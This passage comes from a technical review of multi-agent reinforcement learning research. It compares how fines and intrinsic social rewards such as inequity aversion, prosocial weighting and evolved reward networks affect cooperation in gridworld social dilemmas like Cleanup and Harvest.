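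Later experiments do not settle the question. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* disabled the time-out beam that agents could use against each other and trained pairs of agents averse to being ahead in small versions of Cleanup. The agents learned to earn rewards but kept competing for apples. However, the paper did not run a matching experiment with the beam, and each episode lasted only 50 steps. When Wei and colleagues left the fining beam in, their pairs of inequity-averse agents quickly stopped using it, and both agents cleaned in only 3 of 10 runs, or 2 of 10 when the cleaning beam often failed. The fairness reward therefore worked poorly for pairs with or without a beam, so the beam is unlikely to have made the difference for groups of five.

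Hughes and colleagues report that aversion to being ahead works only if a large proportion of the group shares it, which also limits its use as a replacement for fines. They see a parallel in people, whose aversion to being ahead varies between cultures.

An aversion to being ahead affects only agents who are ahead. Suppose one agent with this aversion joins four selfish ones in Cleanup. Once it starts cleaning, the selfish agents eat the new apples and overtake it. The aversion then no longer lowers its reward, so it has no more reason to clean than they do. The selfish agents are now ahead, but they lack the aversion, so being ahead does not lower their reward. In Harvest, one agent averse to being behind can restrain four selfish agents by fining them, because fines reduce their extrinsic reward, which selfish agents do care about.

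## Do other built-in social rewards work better than fairness?

One weakness of an aversion to being ahead is that it affects only agents that are ahead. A reward that counts other agents' gains also affects agents that are level or behind, because it rises whenever a neighbour gets an apple.

### A share in what others earn

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained agents with a prosocial reward, which is a weighted sum of an agent's own reward and its partner's. In a larger group, the average reward of the others can stand in for the partner's:

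prosocial reward = *s* × own reward + (1 − *s*) × average reward of the others

An agent with *s* = 1 is selfish, and an agent with *s* = 0 counts only what others get.

In the five-player public goods game, contributing costs a player 0.4 and brings each of the others 0.6. A prosocial player therefore does better by contributing if 0.6 × (1 − *s*) is more than 0.4 × *s*, which is true when *s* is below 0.6. This condition is the same however many others contribute, so in this game the prosocial reward removes both fear and greed, while aversion to being ahead removes only greed. But the prosocial player also contributes when nobody else does, and ends with 0.6 while each free-rider has 1.6. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner can exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma.

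Their main results concern Stag Hunts, where fear is the only obstacle to cooperation. Suppose two agents earn 2 each by hunting a stag together, an agent that forages always earns 1, and an agent that hunts alone loses 2. A selfish agent should hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt. With *s* = 0.5, the threshold falls to 37.5%, because leaving a partner to hunt alone now lowers the forager's reward too. In the simplest version of the game, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial.

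The effect weakened in groups. When five agents all played with one another, a single prosocial agent changed little. In a game where everyone's payoff depended on whoever made the least effort, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly. Peysakhovich and Lerer also point out that if an agent has little influence on what others earn, including their rewards in its own mostly adds noise and slows learning.

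*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how much weight agents must put on others' rewards to cooperate in a gridworld dilemma. The agents exchange fixed shares of their rewards, so each learner's objective is exactly the sum above. Seven agents played Commons Harvest and Clean Up, the versions of the two standard games in the Melting Pot suite of multi-agent tests.

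The first experiments used selfish agents, with players added one at a time. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four sustained the orchard in all five runs, but groups of five to seven emptied it. As the group grows, each agent bears a smaller share of the damage it does, so it gains more from overharvesting. An experiment with two agents may therefore be a weak test of any remedy for this dilemma.

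Willis and colleagues then lowered *s* step by step, starting from the selfish policies so that the agents had to unlearn their habits. In Commons Harvest, the group's average reward rose from 208 at *s* = 0.46 to 295 at 0.33 and 540 at 0.29. In Clean Up, the group did best at *s* = 0.25. In one Clean Up run, an agent cleaned full-time, picking no apples and receiving only its share of the others' rewards.

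With seven agents, *s* = 1/7 (about 0.14) in effect gives everyone the group's total reward. The agents could thus put about twice that weight on their own reward and still cooperate. In a second set of runs, they did better with this higher weight than with the full group reward, perhaps because an agent can more easily tell what its own actions earned. But the groups only avoided collapse, and seven agents in Commons Harvest still collected less than a single agent did alone.

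### Aiming for a ratio

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an intrinsic reward by expressing the division as an angle, whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own:

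reward = own reward − *w* × |target angle − observed angle|

An agent with a target of 0° prefers to have all the reward, one with a target of 45° prefers to have as much as the others do on average, and one with a target of 90° prefers the others to have it all. If an agent has earned 10 and the others average 2, the observed angle is about 11°. An agent aiming for 45° is about 34° off target and loses reward in proportion to that gap.

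The angle depends only on the ratio, so 1 apple each matches a 45° target as well as 100 apples each. The target is therefore a fairness preference, and a group can meet it while earning almost nothing. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) later uses the same name for a different formula, which multiplies an agent's own reward by the cosine of its angle and the others' average reward by the sine, then adds the two. At 45° this is the prosocial reward with equal weights, apart from a constant factor. It favours 10 for oneself and 2 for the others over 5 each, whereas McKee and colleagues' intrinsic penalty favours 5 each.

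McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play. One game was Cleanup. The other was HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches, each of which is lost for good only when somebody takes its last apple. Agents had the same fining beam as in Hughes and colleagues' games. In some populations everyone had the same target, and in others the targets varied around a mean. These are average results:

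| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Aiming for equality hardly helped in either game. Populations of pure altruists earned far more reward, but a few agents collected most of it. Every agent preferred the others to have the apples, but some had to eat them for the group to earn reward, and a minority specialised in doing so.

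The mixed populations with a mean of 75° shared their rewards much more evenly than the altruists, and in Cleanup they also earned more than three times as much. In one such population from each game, the agents with higher targets left more of the last apples unpicked, kept farther from other agents, cleaned more, and went to the river while apples were still in view.

McKee and colleagues attribute the advantage to diversity, but their design cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of the mean target. They trained no population in which every agent aimed for 75°, so giving all agents the same intermediate target might have worked just as well. Among the mixed populations, those with a wider spread of targets had a higher median return in HarvestPatch when the mean target was high. In Cleanup, the spread made no significant difference to median return.

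### Altruism and fairness in one formula

The altruists' trouble suggests combining concern for others with some concern for equality. Wei and colleagues, whose inequity-averse pairs did poorly in Cleanup, had trained those pairs as a comparison for a reward of this kind, which they call the Altruistic and Fairness Preference. For two agents with positive rewards, it is

utility = (*s* × own^ρ + (1 − *s*) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

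Here *s* is again the weight on an agent's own reward, and ρ, which can be at most 1, sets how much inequality lowers the utility. At ρ = 1 the formula is the prosocial reward. As ρ falls, the smaller of the two rewards counts for more, until at very low values only the smaller one matters. By the paper's own formula, an agent is indifferent to inequality at ρ = 1, although the paper says this happens at ρ = 0.

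Wei and colleagues set *s* to 0.3 in both games, with ρ = 0.6 in Harvest and ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup. With 10 apples to divide, an agent with this *s* would get these utilities:

| Own apples | Other's apples | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 |

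Without the fairness term, the agent does best by giving everything away, which is how groups of pure altruists end up with a few members eating for the rest. At ρ = 0.2, the agent still favours the other agent, but giving everything away is much worse than an equal split.

Hughes and colleagues compared agents' running sums of past rewards. Wei and colleagues instead applied the formula to the rewards each agent earns in the rest of the episode, with later rewards discounted. This gives an agent that cleans credit for the apples both agents eat afterwards.

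In Cleanup they trained pairs of agents, with ten runs for each method. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode on average. In the harder version, the cleaning beam failed half the time. This is the number of runs in which both agents became cleaners:

| Reward | Standard Cleanup | Harder Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
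| Inequity aversion | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Group's average reward | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In the harder version, pairs with the combined reward earned 0.31 points per step between them, compared with 0.18 for pairs sharing a group reward and 0.14 for inequity-averse pairs. The group-reward pairs cleaned almost as much in total as the combined-reward pairs, but one agent did all the cleaning. The difference from inequity aversion is convincing in this version, but with ten runs each, 6 against 3 could easily be chance.

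Wei and colleagues varied one coefficient at a time and found that the two terms had different effects. Lowering *s* made the agents clean more and share the cleaning more evenly, until *s* became very small and both the rewards and the work became uneven. Lowering ρ left the amount of cleaning about the same but made the agents divide the work and the apples more equally.

In Harvest, pairs with the combined reward earned 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.58 for the group reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity aversion. Inequity aversion therefore did worse than having no social reward. At their peak, the other agents earned about as much as the combined pairs, but they earned less as they learned to empty the orchard. The combined pairs never had this decline. However, Wei and colleagues trained every method from the same random seed in this game, so the ranking could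 change in another run.

Altruism accounted for most of the improvement here too. As *s* fell, the decline in earnings became smaller and then disappeared. Even the selfish pairs earned almost equal amounts, so there was little inequality for fairness to correct. In a test with five agents, varying ρ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference. Only an extreme value of −10 helped, and earnings still declined during training.

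The five-agent test is the most important limit on this study, because all of the study's successes come from pairs of agents. The manuscript also uses a 2022 conference template, although Wei and colleagues posted it only in July 2026, and its comparisons include no method more recent than 2022.

Agents with the combined reward tended not to punish. Wei and colleagues count this as a limitation because punishment helps maintain cooperation among people. The formula makes this almost inevitable. At ρ = 1 and *s* = 0.3, a fine that takes 50 points from the other agent and 1 from the punisher lowers the punisher's utility by 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 50 = 35.3. An agent with this reward therefore has no good way to restrain a partner that does not share its preferences.

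### Rewarding the poorest most

As ρ approaches 0, Wei and colleagues' utility approaches own^*s* × other^(1−*s*), a product that is zero if either agent gets nothing. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use nearly the same idea for larger groups. Each agent maximises

log(own expected return) + *a* × sum of log(expected return) over the others

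where *a* is the level of altruism. With *a* = 1, everyone pursues the same goal, which economists call proportional fairness. Because of the logarithm, raising one agent from 1 apple to 2 counts as much as raising another from 20 to 40. In the learning rule, this means dividing each agent's advantage by its expected return, so an action that helps a poor agent gets a stronger push.

In a two-player dilemma, Xu and colleagues derive how large *a* has to be for mutual cooperation to be stable. Write T for the payoff to a defector facing a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and S for a cooperator facing a defector. The threshold is

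(log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

This requires positive payoffs, and adding the same amount to every payoff changes the threshold for *a*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, *a* must be at least 0.16 if every payoff is raised by 1, but at least 0.28 if every payoff is raised by 10. For a plain weighted sum, the threshold is one third in both cases.

They tested the objective on seven agents in the SocialJax version of Cleanup. With *a* = 1, groups ate about 120 apples per episode, and all seven agents ate similar amounts. Groups trained on the plain sum of rewards ate about 40. In those groups, only two of the seven agents learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient was close to 0.8.

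In the main version of the fair objective, *a* = 0.7 worked best and full altruism worked worst. Performance also dropped when *a* was as low as 0.2. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fully altruistic agent receives credit for harvests it had nothing to do with, while a more self-interested agent learns to pick apples for itself. Willis and colleagues' agents also did best with partial sharing.

Summed reward may have failed because of the training setup, which weakens the comparison. Each episode lasted only 100 steps, and Guo and colleagues, who built SocialJax, trained successful Cleanup groups on the group's total reward. Xu and colleagues also say that seven agents put too little pressure on the apple supply to make it scarce. They did not test a commons game, where scarcity is the problem, and they have no proof that learning converges.

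### Letting the reward evolve

Someone has to choose the weights in all these formulas. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018, a preprint that became a conference paper in 2019) used a process modelled on natural selection to choose them. Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and a very small reward network, which turned everyone's recent rewards into an intrinsic reward. Policies learned within a lifetime in the usual way. Over a longer time, the reward networks of successful agents spread, with small random changes, through a population of 50.

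When groups of five formed at random and each reward network spread according to its own agent's return, the agents earned no more in Cleanup than agents without reward networks, and only moderately more in Harvest. In random groups, contributors and free-riders meet equally generous partners on average, so free-riders earn more and their reward networks spread. A reward network that favours altruism leads its agent to help its four partners, but they may carry different networks that don't lead them to help in return.

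Wang and colleagues found two ways around this:

- **Sorting by cooperativeness.** They ranked agents by how much they had recently cleaned, or in Harvest by how far their return fell below the group's average, and put agents of similar rank together. Contributors then meet contributors and earn 3 each in the public goods game, while free-riders meet free-riders and earn 1. Sorting worked only for agents that also had reward networks.
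- **Sharing a reward network.** All five players in an episode received the same reward network, and the network spread according to the total return of the group. Each policy still spread according to its own agent's return. Groups could form at random, because a selfish reward network now lowered the only score by which it was judged.

Agents with a shared network performed as well in both games as agents with the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues designed by hand. The networks that evolved for Cleanup were simple, and Wang and colleagues interpret them as rewarding an agent whenever others earn something, which is close to a prosocial reward. The Harvest networks gave large weights of opposite sign to their two internal units, which may mean that agents had to respond to overharvesting as well as to others' gains.

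Networks that used past rewards did better than networks that used each agent's estimate of its future rewards, because those estimates are unreliable until the agents have learned to make them. Wei and colleagues avoid this problem by using the rewards that actually followed in the recorded episode.

The shared network does not show that altruism can evolve among individuals left to themselves, because someone has to give every member of a group the same reward network and select it by the group's total payoff. Yaman and colleagues' search similarly selects norms by the group's average payoff. Sorting agents requires a reliable signal of who cooperates, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a signal is not normally available.

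### Has a commons dilemma been solved without fines?

In groups of five, other built-in social rewards probably work better than fairness. Populations of altruists in HarvestPatch earned more than two and a half times as much as selfish ones. Fines are subtracted from those earnings, so heavy fining is unlikely to explain why the altruists earned more. The mixed populations with a mean target of 75° also did well, and their apples weren't concentrated among a few agents. In Wang and colleagues' Harvest, groups with a shared network based on past rewards fined each other less than the less successful groups did.

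Agents could use the beam in all of these experiments, so the results show that they can cooperate with little fining, but not that they would cooperate if fining were impossible. The threat of a fine probably had little effect, because agents that benefit when others gain are worse off when they fine them, and even selfish populations soon stopped using the beam. Running HarvestPatch without the beam would show whether it did.

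The evidence for seven agents comes from Willis and colleagues, who restored harvesting in groups that had already learned to empty the orchard. They do not say whether their agents could hit each other, and they leave the effect of adding sanctions to future work. The evidence that agents can cooperate without fines is therefore weaker for groups of seven than for groups of five.

In the commons, rewards that count others' gains have worked better than fairness alone, which either relied on heavy fines or failed to stop the decline. In Cleanup, some fairness helps keep the work from falling on a few agents. However, all the successful commons experiments had at most seven players, and every agent could observe what the others earned. Every agent also either was given a stake in the others' rewards or belonged to a population with high average concern for them.

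## When do fairness rewards fail?

In most of these experiments, all the agents had the same abilities and got the same reward from an apple. Each could see what the others earned, and most had some built-in concern for them. Outside a simulation, a designer can rarely count on any of these conditions.

### When the same behaviour earns different amounts

Inequity aversion is a good guide to cooperation only if unequal rewards mean that somebody has defected. This is often false in an asymmetric social dilemma, where players receive different rewards from the same outcome even though each still faces the dilemma.

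Demir and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers. The red player has a previous conviction, which adds five years to every sentence. The scaled columns show where each payoff lies between the player's own worst result (0) and best result (1):

| Outcome | Blue | Red | Blue, scaled | Red, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
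| Both cooperate | −1 | −6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Blue cooperates, red defects | −3 | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue defects, red cooperates | 0 | −8 | 1 | 0 |
| Both defect | −2 | −7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When red defects against a cooperating blue player, red gets −5, its best possible payoff, and blue gets −3, its worst. The scaled payoffs, 1 for red and 0 for blue, reflect this. The raw payoffs might make red seem like the one that cooperated, because red's is lower.

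The raw comparison also gives both players the wrong incentives. If both cooperate, blue is 5 ahead, so an aversion to being ahead lowers blue's reward even though blue has done nothing wrong. Red is behind in all four outcomes, so this aversion never affects it. If red is averse to being behind with weight α, it gets −6 − 5α if both cooperate and −5 − 2α if it alone defects, so the aversion raises its gain from defecting from 1 to 1 + 3α. Without the conviction, red would be level with blue if both cooperated and 3 ahead if it alone defected, and an aversion to being ahead with a weight above one third would keep it cooperating.

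Demir and colleagues cite experiments in which people also cooperated less in dilemmas with unequal payoffs, though the results conflict on whether the advantaged or the disadvantaged players defect more.

### Scaling, weighting and local reports

Demir and colleagues propose three changes to inequity aversion and to the target angle of McKee and colleagues.

**Scaling.** Each agent records the lowest and highest values its running sum of rewards has reached and scales its current sum by where it falls between them, as in the table. Agents then compare these scaled sums. Scaling also removes an ambiguity in the target angle. Without it, an agent with 3 points among others averaging −2 has the same observed angle, about −34°, as an agent with −3 points among others averaging 2, even though the first is doing well at the others' expense and the second is losing out to them.

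Scaling also has a drawback, because an agent's range depends on what it has experienced. If others have always kept an agent poor, its maximum is low, so a small improvement puts it near the top of its range and makes it look well off.

**Weighting by influence.** A multiplier strengthens each agent's fairness reward and is meant to be larger for agents with more influence over the environment. With inequity aversion, a larger multiplier makes an agent more averse to being behind others as well as to being ahead of them.

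With local feedback, an agent learns the scaled sums only of the agents it can see. For the others, it uses the most recent estimate that any visible agent can pass on, so agents no longer need to see everyone's rewards at every step.

They tested all this with independent Q-learners in the Coin Game, where an agent cooperates by taking only coins of its own colour, and in ten-agent Harvest with a time-out beam. Each game had one version with unequal rewards and one with unequal abilities:

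| Game | How the agents differ | Original fairness rewards | With the three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | A coin earns one agent 1.5 and the other 0.5 | Some cooperation with inequity aversion, little with the target angle | Faster and fuller cooperation |
| Coins | If one agent takes the other's coin, only its own colour appears for 25 steps | Better than selfish agents | Faster cooperation |
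| Harvest | An apple earns five agents 1.5 and five agents 0.5 | Low earners stop moving or attack high earners | Both types harvest, with fewer time-outs |
| Harvest | Five agents have a wider beam | Inequity aversion widens the gap between the types | The gap closes, with fewer time-outs |

The third row is the clearest example of how a fairness reward can do harm. With inequity aversion, the low earners fell behind even if they harvested as well as the others. Suppose high earners have running sums of 3 and low earners have sums of 1. At this game's weight of 3, each low earner loses 3/9 × 5 × 2 ≈ 3.3 points per step, more than it would earn from six apples. The low earners stopped moving and left the apples to the high earners.

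With the target angle, both types fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that the low earners were targeting the high earners, because removing a high earner narrows the gap between the two types. This is antisocial punishment caused by a fairness reward, since the targets may have done nothing wrong except collect apples that were worth more. The difference in time-outs disappeared with the three changes.

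However, Demir and colleagues compared the original methods only with versions that had all three changes, so the results do not show how much each change contributed. The multipliers make this harder to judge. With inequity aversion in Harvest, they were 4 for low earners and 6 for high earners, so every agent's fairness weight also rose at least fourfold. Some increase makes sense there because scaled differences never exceed 1. With the target angle, the multipliers in Harvest were only 1 and 1.5, so a designer has to choose them for each method as well as for each game. Influence doesn't determine them in any obvious way. In the second version of Coins, the ordinary agent had the larger multiplier (13.5 against 8 with inequity aversion), although the other agent's actions changed which coins appeared.

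The local feedback mattered only in Harvest, because agents in Coins could see the whole grid. In Harvest it worked about as well as full information, but it relies on agents reporting their earnings honestly. A selfish agent could underreport its earnings to avoid attacks from agents whose reward drops when they earn less than others.

### When agents cannot see each other's rewards

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed the reports as well. Their agents estimate what others earn by asking what they would have earned in the same position:

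1. Each agent trains a network to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next.
2. It applies this network to the observations and actions of every other agent.
3. It adds up the predictions in a running sum for each agent, and uses these sums in place of the others' true rewards.

An agent that has eaten apples can recognise when another agent has just earned a point. Its estimate of the other agent's reward matches the true reward only if all agents earn reward from the same events. The agents also need each other's observations during training, which they could not get just by watching each other.

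Mohamed and colleagues combined these estimates with several social preferences, including inequity aversion, which they added to the reward in the usual way, and benevolence, which depends on the other agents' average outcome. Benevolence worked best when they changed the policy update instead of the reward. The agent uses its own value estimates to score whether each of the other agents' steps went better or worse than expected, then adds the average score to its own advantage. If it strips a patch in Harvest, the others' positions become less valuable, their scores fall, and the agent becomes less likely to strip a patch again.

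They also added a look-ahead to inequity aversion, so that an agent credits each other agent with part of what it would itself expect to earn in that agent's position. This matters when the other agent is at the river in Clean Up, where it has earned nothing recently but will soon have apples to eat.

The experiments used versions of Clean Up with five agents and Commons Harvest with seven, plus a simpler game called Escape Room. In Escape Room, five agents each choose to pull a lever, stand at a door or stay put. Pulling costs 1 point. If at least three agents pull at once, the door opens and everyone standing at it earns 10, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. These are average returns over eight runs:

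| Agents | Escape Room: group | Clean Up: group | Clean Up: poorest agent | Commons Harvest: group | Commons Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 27.9 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

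Agents can learn to cooperate without seeing each other's rewards. In Escape Room and Clean Up, estimates of those rewards worked about as well as the true rewards, or better.

### Where the poorest agent gains

The clearest gain for the poorest agent was in Clean Up. Benevolent agents with true rewards collected the most apples, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards collected about 12% fewer apples but shared them almost equally. Their two poorest did about half of the cleaning, not far above the 40% they would have done if all agents had cleaned equally.

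The agents that estimated rewards and those that saw true rewards also differed in other ways, so comparing them does not establish that hiding true rewards makes agents fairer. Only the estimating agents had the look-ahead, which doubled their collective return in Clean Up. Agents with true rewards and a strong aversion to being ahead stopped eating because a cleaner always looked poor to them, so tuning settled on a weak aversion. In the seven-agent setting, estimating agents without the look-ahead still earned 1,069, compared with 345 for inequity-averse agents with true rewards. But the two groups' weights also differed, and Mohamed and colleagues say they have not tested their explanation directly.

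In Escape Room, in every group that learned to open the door, the agents at the lever received −1, and the same agents took this loss in every episode. To spread the loss, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes, and reduced the value of an agent's gains if that agent had been ahead. When agents had both inequity aversion and the ledger, the poorest agent earned 1.3 per episode, and the agents shared the lever in all eight runs.

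The group's total fell to 13.1, about three quarters of the best possible, because the agents had no way to agree whose turn it was. Each agent pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If five agents choose independently, the probability that exactly three pull is 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² ≈ 0.18, which matches the observed frequency.

### Why Commons Harvest is the exception

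In Commons Harvest, benevolent agents with estimated rewards earned twice as much as selfish agents but much less than benevolent agents with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues give two reasons why the estimates are poor in this game.

One difficulty is that agents must predict rewards from colour images of the game. A separate network for this learned too slowly, so the researchers attached a small predictor to the visual features that the agent's policy had already learned. Those features help the agent choose actions, but nothing in the training made them useful for recognising rewards.

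The other reason is the fining beam, which takes 50 points from its target. The predictor learns by minimising half the squared error. Predicting 0 adds 0.5 to this total when the agent has eaten an apple, but 1,250 when it has lost 50 points. Missing one fine therefore counts as much as missing 2,500 apples, so the predictor mostly learns to predict fines.

A large fine can also distort reward estimates for scenes in which no one is fined. A predictor trained on squared error learns the average reward across scenes it cannot tell apart. If 2% of those scenes include a hit, the fines lower the prediction for all of them by 1 point, so an agent that has just eaten an apple may seem to have earned nothing.

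Better estimates would not necessarily help the poorest agent. Even with true rewards, one agent collected about 560 of the benevolent group's 657 points. The poorest agent did better in selfish groups than in groups with any of the social preferences in the table, because selfish agents were almost equally poor. It did better still in a control experiment that only rescaled each agent's own reward, where it earned 31 points.

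Inequity aversion with true rewards failed for a different reason. Its average of −1,935 could only come from agents fining each other heavily. The average is very imprecise because results varied so much between runs, but the losses fit the cycle of revenge that the fairness formula makes possible. The estimating agents avoided this mainly because tuning gave them a weaker aversion to being behind.

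### Narrower views and different tastes

Mohamed and colleagues also limited each agent's view in the two gridworlds to a 15 × 15 window. Benevolent agents that used the estimates in the policy update still earned about 1,280 in Clean Up. Inequity-averse agents earned nothing, although their estimates of current rewards remained accurate.

The look-ahead caused the failure. The agent now had to judge others' prospects from views of places it might never have seen, and it reacted to gaps that did not exist. Removing the look-ahead raised the group's return from 0 to 111. Agents with true rewards earned 573 without the look-ahead and nothing when it was added. The look-ahead had made fairness rewards work when agents could see the whole map.

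In another test, two of the five agents in Clean Up got 2 points per apple and the others got 1. Agents that estimated each other's rewards assumed everyone got the same points per apple as they did, so they were in effect comparing how many apples each had eaten. For this kind of inequality, that has much the same effect as the scaling of Demir and colleagues, because an agent no longer looks richer just for getting more points per apple. In inequity-averse groups, the poorest agent ended with 224 points when agents used estimated rewards, compared with 117 when they used true rewards.

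The test does not show whether judging others by one's own taste can mislead an agent, because even agents that saw the true rewards did not treat those with the stronger taste for apples differently. The method also does not work for agents that earn reward from entirely different events, since an agent cannot learn from its own experience what an event is worth if it never gets reward from it.

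### When some agents do not share the preference

Neither scaling nor estimated rewards help if other agents have no concern for fairness. In the experiments of Hughes and colleagues, aversion to being ahead worked only when a large share of the group had it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) point out in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that other types of agent exploited the prosocial agents in that work and in one other early study.

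The same team studied larger mixed groups in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024). Sixteen Q-learners played a Prisoner's Dilemma over 30,000 episodes. In each episode, every agent saw the others' last moves, chose a partner and played one round. Each player received a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 4 and the cooperator 0.

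Selfish agents learned from these payoffs. The others learned only from an intrinsic reward based on a moral principle, so the payoffs mattered to them only if they entered that reward. These were the four prosocial types:

| Type | Intrinsic reward |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | the sum of both players' payoffs |
| Rule-following | −5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated last time, otherwise 0 |
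| Equality-minded | 1 minus the difference between the payoffs divided by their sum |
| Kind | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

Four antisocial types had opposite rewards, such as 5 points for every defection. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the other types.

Selfish and antisocial agents generally earned more from the game than prosocial ones, and rule-following agents earned the least. The rule-following agents could break their rule only by defecting against a cooperator, so choosing a known defector carried no risk of breaking it. They learned to choose such partners but still cooperated with them. The defectors earned 4 points each time, and Tennant and colleagues note that no agent in the population penalised them for it.

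Equality-minded agents get a reward of 1 whether both players cooperate or both defect, so the reward gives them no reason to prefer mutual cooperation, the better outcome. McKee and colleagues' target angle has the same weakness. Even when equality-minded agents formed the majority, they cooperated only about 40% of the time.

Yet the selfish agent cooperated most in this population, also at nearly 40%. Tennant and colleagues attribute its behaviour to the cooperation of its equality-minded partners, but that cannot fully explain it. Against a partner that cooperates 40% of the time whatever happens, a selfish agent earns an average of 2.2 by defecting and only 1.2 by cooperating. The equality-minded agents probably responded to what the selfish agent did. They get their full reward by matching a partner's move, so a known defector could expect defection in return. A fairness reward can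 therefore restrain a selfish agent if it leads others to sanction defectors by no longer cooperating with them.

### Who would install a fairness reward?

In these experiments, a researcher chooses the rewards for every agent. If agents belong to different owners, each owner chooses its own agent's rewards and probably cares about what the agent earns from the environment. Selfish agents earned more in Tennant and colleagues' populations, which suggests that such an owner would often leave out the fairness reward.

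In the five-player public goods game, each owner gets 3 if every agent contributes. An owner whose agent keeps its unit while the other four contribute gets 3.4. If the unselfish agents always contribute, the owners face the same dilemma as their agents, because each owner gains 0.4 by making their agent selfish, whatever the other owners do.

Aversion to being ahead changes this calculation because it makes cooperation conditional. Suppose the other four agents have this aversion with a weight of 0.5, and the fifth does not contribute its unit. Each of the four gets a utility of 2.4 if it keeps contributing and 2.425 if it stops. Each would therefore do better to stop, and when all four do, the selfish agent's owner gets 1 instead of 3. With a weight of 0.7, stopping yields a utility of only 2.275, so the four keep contributing and the selfish agent's owner still gets 3.4.

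An owner has a reason to give its agent a fairness reward if a single selfish agent would end the whole group's cooperation, but little reason if the other agents would tolerate the selfishness. Cooperation that one selfish agent can end is risky for everyone, because one faulty agent would end it too. The owner's reason also depends on the other agents noticing the free-rider and responding, and on the owner foreseeing this.

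Wang and colleagues' evolution experiments give some indirect evidence, because reward networks helped randomly formed groups in Cleanup only when all five players shared the same network. A company that runs every agent in a group could give them all the same reward. Rival companies would need an agreement and a way to check what reward each agent had learned from. Mohamed and colleagues point out that makers of autonomous vehicles have no reason to report their objectives to each other. Without such reports, an agreement would be hard to check.

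### Reaching agents that someone else controls

Fines do not require access to another agent's reward function. They lower the extrinsic reward that a selfish agent and its owner are trying to increase, so fines that outweigh the gain from defecting make contributing the better policy for that agent.

Fines work only if the agent learns from them. An agent whose policy was fixed before it met the group will keep defecting, and both it and whoever fines it will lose points. Punishment that adapts when it fails, like that of Tang and colleagues, limits the punisher's losses but does not stop such a defector. A time-out still protects an orchard, because removing the defector works whether or not it learns.

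Fines may not deter an agent even if it keeps learning. One antisocial type in Tennant and colleagues' populations gets 5 points of reward for every defection. It would ignore a fine on its payoffs, since they are not part of its reward. Another antisocial type gets more reward the lower the two players' combined payoff is, so a fine would increase its reward. An owner who cares about the payoffs might still retrain or replace the agent. Deterrence would then depend on the owner noticing the losses and tracing them to the agent's behaviour.

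## Can agents cooperate with neither fines nor built-in social rewards?

In Tennant and colleagues' populations, the selfish agent probably cooperated because its equality-minded partners responded to defection by defecting. Selfish agents could retaliate in this way without a fining beam or any concern for fairness. They could also reward each other for cooperating, or cooperate only with agents that have a good reputation.

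### Cooperating until a partner takes advantage

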